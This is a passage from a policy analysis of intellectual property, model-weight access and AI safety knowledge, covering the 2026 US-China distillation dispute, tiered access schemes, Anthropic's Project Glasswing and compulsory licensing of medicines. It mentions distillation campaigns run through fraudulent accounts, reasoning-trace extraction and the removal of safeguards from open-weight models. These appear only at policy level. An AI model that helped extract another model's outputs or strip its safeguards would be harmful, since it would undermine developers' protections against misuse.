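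This control may be less reassuring to a health ministry that relies on somebody else's system. An owner who can update a model can also withdraw it, and the owner's government can, in effect, do the same. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times in September 2026, cites a Financial Times report that Washington had for a time used export controls to curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

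### The dispute over distillation

The arguments about money, security and control came together in 2026 in a quarrel between the United States and China over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is common. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones.

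*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from training competing models on those companies' outputs, and Toner thinks that reconstructing a rival's training data in this way might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

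American developers made their accusations public in February. OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as The News reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account, tracing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. More than 13 million of these came from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful abilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost", which is the incentive argument again. The figures are unusually specific, but they come from Anthropic, the injured party.

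The White House took up the developers' complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale copying. In it he called distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem but saw "nothing innovative about systematically extracting and copying the innovations of American industry", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He also thought the copiers' gains might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

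The fullest official statement came on 8 September, in a joint advisory on distillation from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised American developers to share intelligence about the campaigns and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspected copying. This last safeguard depends on secrecy, and the agencies noted that the copiers already run quality checks to detect it.

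Some details in the advisory are shaky. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, one of which they said came out in early 2025. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. Neither point shows that the campaigns didn't happen.

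The claim that distillation is central to Chinese progress has weaker support. Toner testified in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but she thought it unlikely to be their main way of keeping up. She explained that distillation doesn't let a developer copy a whole model, only speed up or skip some of the steps in building its own. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security analysis whose author favours sanctions on the copiers, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any one Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

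According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials answered at talks in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard technique. The official said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment. Later that month, the commerce ministry claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The day after the agencies published their advisory, a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technical approach and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li, who reported this reply, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

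Developers also say that copying is dangerous because copied models can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. In February Anthropic called such models "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and by October its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that companies had released them without "proportionally robust safeguards". This is plausible, because a copier who collects millions of answers to programming questions learns very little about when to refuse, and Claude's answers don't include the classifiers that monitor its traffic.

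If the worry is that copied models lack safeguards, though, the developer could share its safety methods with the copiers. Publishing a method for training refusals would not undo a copier's gains, but it would remove one excuse for releasing an unprotected model. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that a careless company would ignore the method, and that users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model anyway. These replies are reasons to doubt that sharing would help much, but they don't show that it would do harm.

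Measures against distillation can also get in the way of safety work. Anthropic reported that its new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Earlier in the year it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often abused but honest researchers also use. OpenAI has concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which attempts to extract these traces succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers need the traces too, because they are often the first place where an operator can see an AI agent going wrong.

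### What the argument has to show

The case for ownership depends on evidence that developers respond to exclusive rights by producing safety research that would not otherwise exist. In the ten-country example, three rich countries could together pay for the method and publish it, for a total gain of 15. An exclusive right at a price of 4 gives a gain of 10, so it is better only if the three countries would not have funded the method. That may well be the case, given how badly countries cooperate. But exclusive rights can also cause waste. If two developers race for the same right and each spends 10, the world pays 20 for a method that brings the five rich countries benefits of 20, leaving no net gain.

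The case for keeping safety research proprietary also has to be about safety knowledge in particular. Much of what developers and governments said in 2026 was about protecting what models can do. Toner lists model weights, methods of building models, training data and chip designs as commercially sensitive secrets. Her list of what the public and governments need to know includes the results of risk tests, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, and the reasons developers think their precautions are enough. She told the senators that the two lists barely overlap, and that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding the second kind of information.

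Safety techniques are harder to classify. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a training recipe, which Toner counts among the sensitive secrets. The important part of such a recipe may be only a sentence or two long. A careful developer in another country would also want it. For techniques like this, defenders of ownership have to show that a rival or an attacker would gain more from the recipe than people lose when other developers go without it. They also have to explain why the owner couldn't license it to those developers on terms that prevent leaks.

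## Should model weights be guarded or open?

Many people who want developers to publish their safety methods would still lock up the weights of the most powerful models. A paper on how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests helps other developers do the same. But anyone who has the weights can use all of the model's capabilities and retrain it until it stops refusing. Other supporters of shared methods think locking up the weights defeats the purpose of sharing, because outsiders can't study or adapt a model they can't run, and countries without their own AI companies end up depending on whoever has the weights.

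### Publishing methods, guarding weights

Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw their copies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, pointed out that one bad release decision creates risks worldwide, indefinitely. Releasing weights is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which most developers' caution achieves little if one of them releases a dangerous model.

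Licence terms do little to solve this. Companies that publish weights often forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. To enforce such a term, a company has to find out about the use and then find a court with jurisdiction over the user. Özcan and colleagues argue that evidence of safety should determine how openly a developer releases a model. They concede that one company can currently freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

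Kembery and colleagues warned that too much caution could also concentrate power and delay research that would make later models safer. They break access down into which parts of a model are shared, with whom, and for what uses, which leaves many options between keeping a model on a secure server and letting anyone download it. A developer might let a health ministry adjust a model on the developer's servers, and let an auditor inspect the weights there, without giving either a copy.

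### A proposal with three tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a set of rules for graded access. Public bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, would decide who may use which systems.

| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Education and training | Research and development | The most consequential work |
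| **Capability** | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| **Who gets access** | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Identified users, on terms that tighten as capability rises | Vetted organisations, for vetted purposes |
| **Weights** | Open | Open or restricted | Not public |
| **Records** | None needed | Who used it and how | Full logs |

The regulator rates each system on four scales and puts it in the highest tier that any of them indicates. The first scale is capability, where the most important evidence for separating Tier 2 from Tier 3 comes from tests of whether a model helps people do things like build biological weapons or break into computers. The second is autonomy, which runs from level 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, for one that can acquire resources or launch further agents. The third measures how much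 harm a failure could do where people use the system, as in aviation or defence. The fourth combines the developer's declared purpose for the system with the developer's evidence that it is safe, and a developer can't get a lower tier by calling a powerful model educational.

Suppose the ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions. The model's capability puts it in Tier 2, and nothing else about it indicates a higher tier, so the ministry may be able to download it. If the ministry then lets the same model update patient records by itself all day, that is autonomy level 3, which pushes the system towards Tier 3, where nobody may download the weights. But both systems use the same weights file. If the regulator rated the file by its declared use, anyone could download it and build the autonomous version. If it rated the file by the most dangerous system that somebody might build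 from it, very few capable models would stay in Tier 2.

The safety test creates a similar difficulty. Toh and Jain ask whether a model's safeguards survive an attempt to train them away. If they don't, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Toh and Jain themselves say such attempts succeed cheaply, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would allow few open releases in Tier 2.

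Toh and Jain also express the principle as a formula. In simplified notation, let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download, and let R(X) be the expected harm at that breadth. The regulator should allow the largest X for which R(X) ≤ L, where L is the most harm it will tolerate. R grows with X because wider access weakens the regulator's controls. Toh and Jain assign no numbers to these quantities, so a regulator can't yet use the formula to decide a case. The formula also leaves out the harm that access would prevent. This is a serious omission for a model that finds security flaws, because a hospital that can't use the model may leave open a hole that an attacker later finds.

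Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect the system to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it. None of their conditions for Tier 3 access covers how access should be divided among countries, which became the main complaint when a company ran its own tiered system.

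### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists some of the flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders could use the model to find and fix such flaws, but criminals could use it to break in. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before other companies built similar models.

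Anthropic's eleven named launch partners were all American. They included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations, and promised the participants up to $100 million in free use. Until June the only group outside the United States known to have access was the British government's AI Security Institute, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

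On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them, but a person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a partial list of countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one of the fourteen that isn't a high-income country, and none is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

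Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by noting that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it favours companies that sell software worldwide, which are mostly in rich countries. A patient records system that a local contractor wrote for a country of eight million would affect far fewer than 100 million people, however badly its failure harmed patients.

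In economists' terms, Glasswing made a protective tool a club good, but many of the tool's products are closer to public goods. When a member repairs a flaw in Linux, every clinic that runs Linux can install the repair for free. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch, and later announced a further $35 million fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The ministry therefore benefits without being a member, but not for software that only it uses, because no member has a reason to scan it.

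By September, attackers could download the Zhipu model, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attack tools. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation with either model needs four months to find and fix its worst flaws. Members that joined in April would have finished in August, before attackers could download anything comparable. Those that joined in June would have finished in October, after about a month of exposure. A ministry that had to wait for the Zhipu model would have started in September, at the same time as the attackers, and finished in January. The ministry might have got access to another model sooner, since OpenAI offered a similar one to a larger group of verified defenders. But the order in which these organisations were protected depends on who was on the membership list, not on the assumed four months.

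*Claude Mythos*, a paper from an Argentine foundation, describes the scheme as "international allocation without an international mandate" and points out that none of the named launch partners came from the Global South. The Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha argues more broadly in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) that poorer countries get less warning, take no part in the testing and have no say in which risks count. Nugraha suggests a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" through which they would share warnings and bargain together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) gives similar advice to middle powers such as Britain and Japan, arguing that AI companies want their trust as customers.

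Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so members were at most about 0.1 per cent of them. Its defence is that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It added that checking and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. If so, a ministry without engineers would have gained little from joining.

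Access has since become wider and more formal. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a new three-tier scheme, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defence teams and individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission, and it requires evidence such as an international security certificate or staff with recognised qualifications. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. A ministry's security team could now plausibly get the lowest tier. A small testing firm in a country where few people hold the qualifications would find the middle tier much harder to get, and a firm in a country on bad terms with Washington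 probably can't expect the highest.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights say that holding the weights is useful for safety. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether its assistant gives dangerous advice in a language that few developers work in. If the model runs on a foreign company's servers, the ministry can test it, but the company may later update the model and make the results out of date. With the weights, the ministry can keep the version it tested, train it on local medical guidance, and keep patients' data in the country. Kembery and colleagues also warned that limits on retraining fall hardest on people who speak languages the models handle badly. Toh and Jain accept most of these benefits and designed their lower two tiers to preserve them.

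The other argument for open weights is that they make users less dependent on a provider. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using that model or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to turn both models off for all customers to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington lifted the restriction about three weeks later and also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. A ministry that had built its clinics' assistant on Fable 5 would have lost it in an evening, whereas nobody else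 could have switched off a model running on the ministry's own machines.

Companies also decide which countries to serve. Claude was unavailable in the Democratic Republic of the Congo until September 2026, and *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people there got around this, often by disguising their location. The Congolese government announced that Claude had become available after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither side explained what had led to the change.

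Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper begins with the distribution of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 have centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Most countries therefore can't train a leading model, and downloading one is among the few ways they can have a capable model of their own. Smaller versions of such models run on ordinary servers.

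Restrictions meant to reduce risk may only move it. If governments limit open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through unofficial channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, the authorities would see less of what people are doing.

Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, which shows that people evade controls on chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 security managers, 69 per cent suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools, but most of those tools run on somebody else's servers. No government has yet restricted open weights on a large scale, so nobody has measured the effects. Mbaya's account of the Congo may be closer to what Gomes has in mind, because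 people there who couldn't get a model officially kept using it unofficially.

Open weights also provide only limited independence. Gomes acknowledges that a country that can run someone else's model can't necessarily train its own. No one can withdraw the ministry's copy, but it will become outdated, and the ministry will need another company to publish a better one. Civil society groups tend to be more hopeful. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

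Gomes proposes supervising the chips and leaving the weights open. New AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant part that could prove, for instance, how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the model. Regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union would check the proofs, and an international agency loosely modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspectors would oversee the system. This would take years, since older chips would lack the part. It could also replace dependence on a model company with dependence on whoever controls the chip, so Gomes wants any remote restriction of a chip to require the agreement of several parties.

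The plan uses intellectual property only for the tamper-resistant parts. Gomes proposes that the standard for proving compliance be open to all, while the companies that design these parts get patents on their designs for a limited period. Other manufacturers could make compatible parts under licence or once the patents expired, as generic drug makers do under TRIPS. This modest use of patent law would widen access to the checking equipment, but not to any model. Article 31 of TRIPS also limits compulsory licences for semiconductor technology, so a country that wanted a local firm to make and sell the parts would usually need the patent owner to agree.

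### How far behind open-weight models are

The stakes of this disagreement depend on how long a guarded model stays ahead of those anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The five months between Mythos Preview and the Zhipu model are close to the four-month average.

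These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months over the whole history of competition between open and closed models.

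With a lag of this size, guarding weights gains time and little else. Glasswing made sense because its members had repairs to make in the extra months. A company that withholds a model without a plan for using the time mostly postpones the problem. The lag is also a reason to publish safety methods quickly. If a developer learns how to make a new kind of model behave safely, the makers of open-weight models will need that method within about half a year, and it will be much less useful to them after they release the weights.

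The lag also weakens the argument that companies should open their best models immediately. A clinic assistant that is four months out of date is still good, and the ministry can have it for the cost of the computers. The lag matters much more for security, where an attacker may use the newer model against a defender with the older one. The lag is short only because a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, choose to give their weights away. If they stopped, perhaps because the Chinese government told them to, countries that depend on open weights would fall further behind every month.

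### The questions in dispute

The disagreements over ownership, shared methods and open weights reduce to five questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

- **Is intellectual property the obstacle?** Anthropic used no patent to keep countries out of Glasswing. It kept the model on its own servers and chose its customers. If most safety knowledge is like that, changing patent law will do little for the ministry.
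- **Would weaker rights cut investment?** The case for ownership assumes that developers would do less safety research if governments could override their rights. They may do much of it for other reasons.
- **Can the law reach secrets?** A government can license a patent without the owner's consent, but it is much harder to make a company hand over weights or know-how that it has never published.
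- **What else keeps knowledge from spreading?** A method that is free to copy may still go unused for lack of computers, engineers or money.
- **Can people share safety without sharing capability?** Mythos Preview found flaws for defenders, and the same skill would have served an attacker. The more often a safety tool is like this, the weaker the case for giving it to everyone.

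## What compulsory licensing did for access to medicines

Since TRIPS took effect, governments have issued or threatened enough compulsory licences on medicines for researchers to tally the results. These licences have worked more often than their reputation suggests, but most of the successes involved HIV pills, most of which came from India.

### Counting the licences

In *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, Montgomery Dunn, Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues made the fullest count of compulsory licensing cases. They searched two medical databases and a legal one, and found 39 possible cases that nobody had listed before. After checking these against official documents, or with people who knew the facts, they rejected 23 and added the other 16 to a database kept by 't Hoen's organisation, Medicines Law & Policy. A case counts if a government licensed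 a patented medicine, announced that it meant to, or was formally asked to.

They counted 149 cases between 2001 and 2024. The figures for each period in the table follow from their totals and percentages.

| | 2001–2016 | 2017–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 113 | 36 | 149 |
| **Government issued the licence** | 79 | 12 | 91 |
| **No licence** | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| **Still undecided** | 0 | 9 | 9 |

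In 23 of the 49 cases that ended without a licence, the patent owner had made an offer: 14 discounts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. So in 114 of the 149 cases, about three-quarters, the government either issued a licence or got something in return for not issuing one. This is the most favourable reading, because some of these companies might have lowered their prices anyway.

Governments issued licences in 70 per cent of the cases up to 2016 and in 33 per cent of those since. Nine of the recent cases are undecided, but even if governments granted all nine, the recent figure would rise only to 58 per cent. The mix of cases has also changed. High-income countries accounted for 15 per cent of cases between 2005 and 2014 and 54 per cent in the following decade. Over the whole period, they issued licences in 42 per cent of their cases, compared with 65 per cent in developing countries.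 Requests now tend to concern cancer and rare diseases instead of HIV, and many come from patient groups. Only three of the 32 cases that began with a public campaign ended in a licence.

Unlike the famous disputes, most cases in the earlier period were routine purchases of HIV drugs that attracted little publicity, according to *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the count. The supplier wanted an assurance that nobody would sue, and the government provided the paperwork. In another 26 cases, governments told the supplier that the country had no relevant patent. They were wrong in 22 of them, but the generic drugs still arrived.

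The count has serious limits. It treats a case as a success once the government issues the licence, even if the government never buys the drug. It gives a licence for a few thousand patients the same weight as one for a whole country. Most importantly, it doesn't show how many people received treatment who would otherwise have gone without.

Evidence on prices is better. *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021) summarises work by Urias and Ramani, who gathered data on 24 licences in eight countries and found that prices fell by 66 to 74 per cent on average. Governments tend to license a drug when a much cheaper copy is available, so a licence for a typical medicine would probably save less. Tenni and colleagues reviewed 91 quantitative studies of intellectual property and medicines and concluded that the TRIPS flexibilities can improve access, but they found few studies of the poorest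 places.

Compulsory licences directly covered only a tiny share of HIV medicines. In another study that Mermelstein and Stevens review, Beall and Attaran matched developing countries' purchases of generic HIV drugs to the legal route that could have allowed each one. Where there was a patent, voluntary licences applied to over 78 per cent of the volume purchased and compulsory licences to 0.25 per cent. But 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues report that companies often granted voluntary licences because a government had threatened a compulsory one, an effect that a comparison of volumes can't capture.

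### Four countries

Brazil treats HIV free of charge, so the government pays for the drugs. In 2006 the American company Merck charged it $580 a year per patient for the HIV drug efavirenz. That was less than the $697 Merck charged middle-income countries with similar HIV rates, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, but Indian manufacturers were selling copies for about $165. The government turned down Merck's offer of a 30 per cent cut and in May 2007 issued its first compulsory licence. About 75,000 Brazilians were taking the drug, so saving $415 on each comes to about $31 million a year, close to the $30 million reported in *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*.

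Brazil first imported the Indian drug. Its state laboratory didn't deliver its own version until early 2009, because its chemists had to work out parts of the manufacturing process themselves.

Thailand issued compulsory licences for seven medicines. The first, in November 2006, was for the HIV drug efavirenz, whose price then fell from about 1,400 baht a month to 650, by the health ministry's figures. In January 2007 the ministry licensed another HIV drug, lopinavir/ritonavir, and the heart drug clopidogrel, and a year later it licensed four cancer drugs. Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011), who worked for the same ministry, estimated in *Government use licenses in Thailand* that 84,158 more patients would get the seven drugs over five years.

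Baker (2025) repeats this estimate in *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation*, but much of it was a forecast. When Yamabhai and colleagues finished collecting data in September 2008, none of the generic cancer drugs had arrived. Clopidogrel, which accounts for nearly half the patients, was only just arriving, so they estimated how many people would need it. They also counted 1,846 patients on the cancer drug imatinib, although Thailand suspended that licence because Novartis agreed to supply the drug free. The evidence for efavirenz is stronger, and the drug accounts for about half of the estimated economic benefit.

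The United States reacted quickly by moving Thailand into a more serious category on its Trade Representative's yearly list of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers weak. In July 2007 it also ended duty-free entry for Thai gold jewellery, flat-screen televisions and a type of plastic. A Thai trade official blamed the licences, but nobody proved the connection. Exports of the three products to the United States fell, but Thailand's total exports rose, and Yamabhai and colleagues found no relationship between the licences and foreign investment.

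*A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) reports that Abbott, the American company that made the HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir, refused to launch several newer drugs in Thailand. In April and July of the year it refused, Abbott offered 40 more low- and middle-income countries a lower price for lopinavir/ritonavir. Thailand's compulsory licence may well have prompted both decisions, in which case it reduced Thai patients' access to new medicines but made an HIV drug cheaper elsewhere. Thailand seems to have issued no compulsory licences since 2008.

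In India, a private company, Natco, applied for a compulsory licence to copy sorafenib, a drug for advanced liver and kidney cancer. The German company Bayer sold it for about 280,000 rupees a month, then about $5,500. In March 2012 the patent controller granted the licence, finding that Bayer was reaching only about 2 per cent of the patients who needed the drug, that patients could not reasonably afford it, and that Bayer was not making it in India. Natco could charge no more than 8,800 rupees a month, about $175, and had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6 per cent, which an appeal board later raised to 7.

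*Profits First, Health Second* quotes Marijn Dekkers, then Bayer's chief executive, on the case: "We did not develop this product for the Indian market." He added that Bayer had made it for Western patients who could afford it. Indian courts upheld the licence. The US Trade Representative responded with a special review of India's intellectual property rules.

In Colombia, campaigners asked for a compulsory licence for imatinib, which treats leukaemia. Colombian law requires the government to first declare that the licence is in the public interest, which it did in 2016. Novartis and the Swiss and American governments objected. According to 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, American officials threatened to withdraw financial support for Colombia's peace process. Colombia didn't issue the licence, but used its price-control powers to cut the drug's price by about 44 per cent.

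Colombia went further with the HIV drug dolutegravir, declaring the public interest in 2023 and issuing the licence in 2024. Its officials predicted that costs would fall by up to 90 per cent. The patent owner, ViiV, and its parent company, GSK, opposed the licence and then appealed against it. Baker attributes the government's persistence to years of campaigning by patient groups and perhaps to a progressive administration.

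### From Canada to Rwanda

The special procedure for countries that can't make their own drugs, now Article 31*bis* of TRIPS, had led to only one completed licence by the end of 2024. That licence began with Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that wanted a single pill combining three HIV drugs. Apotex, Canada's largest generic manufacturer, agreed to make it in December 2004, and the first tablets left for Rwanda in September 2008. The table breaks down those 45 months, using dates from Weber and Mills and from Canada's 2010 statement to the WTO, which KEI published as *Canada's Intervention to TRIPS Council*.

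| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's cabinet adds the pill to the list of drugs that firms may export | December 2004 to September 2005 | 9 |
| Apotex prepares its safety application | September to December 2005 | 3 |
| Health Canada, the drug regulator, reviews the pill | December 2005 to June 2006 | 6 |
| Apotex and charities look for a country willing to order it | June 2006 to July 2007 | 13 |
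| Apotex asks the patent owners for licences, then gets a compulsory one | July to September 2007 | 2 |
| Rwanda prepares and holds a tender, which Apotex wins | September 2007 to May 2008 | 8 |
| Apotex makes the first shipment | May to September 2008 | 4 |

Canada told the WTO that its procedures had taken just over two months, but that figure covers only the licence itself. The total was 17 months including the cabinet's list and the regulator's approval, which Canadian law required but the WTO's rules did not.

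Finding a country to buy the drug took the most time. Apotex couldn't apply for a licence without naming the buyer, and the countries that Médecins Sans Frontières approached didn't want to be named. They feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank, according to Weber and Mills. Liu (2023), in *Beyond Compulsory Licensing*, adds that drug companies and rich countries had recently threatened Thailand and Brazil. Rwanda agreed to be named after the Clinton Foundation put it in touch with Apotex.

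The patents also belonged to several firms, three of which would not license them without further conditions. Informal talks had taken about six months before Rwanda came forward. None of the owners ultimately opposed the compulsory licence, and Apotex won the tender. *Delivery past due* (Elliott, 2008) puts its price at $146 per patient per year, compared with $176 for the cheapest published generic. Apotex could offer this price because it charged only for the ingredients. It sent a second shipment in September 2009, and the two shipments together could treat about 21,000 people for a year.

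It isn't clear how much the licence helped patients in Rwanda. Cronin reported in Intellectual Property Watch that Médecins Sans Frontières had welcomed it but pointed out that the country was already importing generic versions. The licence gave Rwanda a pill that was easier to take and slightly cheaper. But a second country would have had to start the process again, and Apotex said it was reluctant to repeat it unless Canada simplified the law.

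### Prices and launch dates

The country cases can't show how patents affect access in general, because governments choose which drugs to license. Two well-known economic studies of the general question reached conclusions that look contradictory.

Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia (2006), in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, studied quinolones, a family of antibiotics. They used sales data from a period when Indian firms were still free to sell copies of drugs patented elsewhere. From these data they estimated how Indian buyers responded to prices, then calculated what would happen if patents forced the Indian versions off the market. They put the loss to India at about $305 million a year, roughly half the yearly sales of all antibiotics of this general type. Most of the loss would have fallen on patients, and the foreign patent owners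 would have gained far less than patients lost. Part of the loss came from reduced availability rather than price, because the Indian firms' products were easier to find in pharmacies.

In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman followed the launch of 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Drugs arrived sooner in countries with longer and stronger patent protection, and later in countries that controlled prices. A company has less reason to pay for local approval and marketing if competitors can copy the drug as soon as doctors start prescribing it.

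Both findings can be true because one study measured how much a country loses when it gives up cheap copies it already has, and the other measured how soon a drug arrives. Suppose that with a patent, the owner launches a drug in year 1 and reaches 10,000 new patients a year. Without one, the owner stays away, and the drug is unavailable until local firms start selling copies in year 4 and reach 50,000 new patients a year. After three years, the drug has reached 30,000 people with the patent and nobody without it. After ten years, the totals are 100,000 and 350,000. These invented numbers illustrate why a country might prefer patents for a drug it needs urgently and copies for one it will use for decades.

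A compulsory licence could give the country both benefits. If the owner launches in year 1 and the government licenses a local firm from year 4, the ten-year total is at least 380,000. The country gets both benefits only if the owner launches as early as it would have without the risk of a licence. Abbott's refusal to launch new drugs in Thailand suggests that companies respond to this risk, at least for a time. An early launch may also do little for most patients. Bayer was already selling sorafenib in India when the controller found that the drug reached about one patient in fifty.

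### The Medicines Patent Pool

India began granting product patents on medicines in 2005, so generic manufacturers there could no longer freely copy new HIV drugs. They can get permission through the Medicines Patent Pool. Unitaid, an international agency that buys medicines with money from a levy on air tickets, set up the pool in 2010. The pool negotiates a licence with a patent owner and then offers sublicences to qualified generic firms, which usually pay a royalty and may sell the drug in about 90 to 100 countries.

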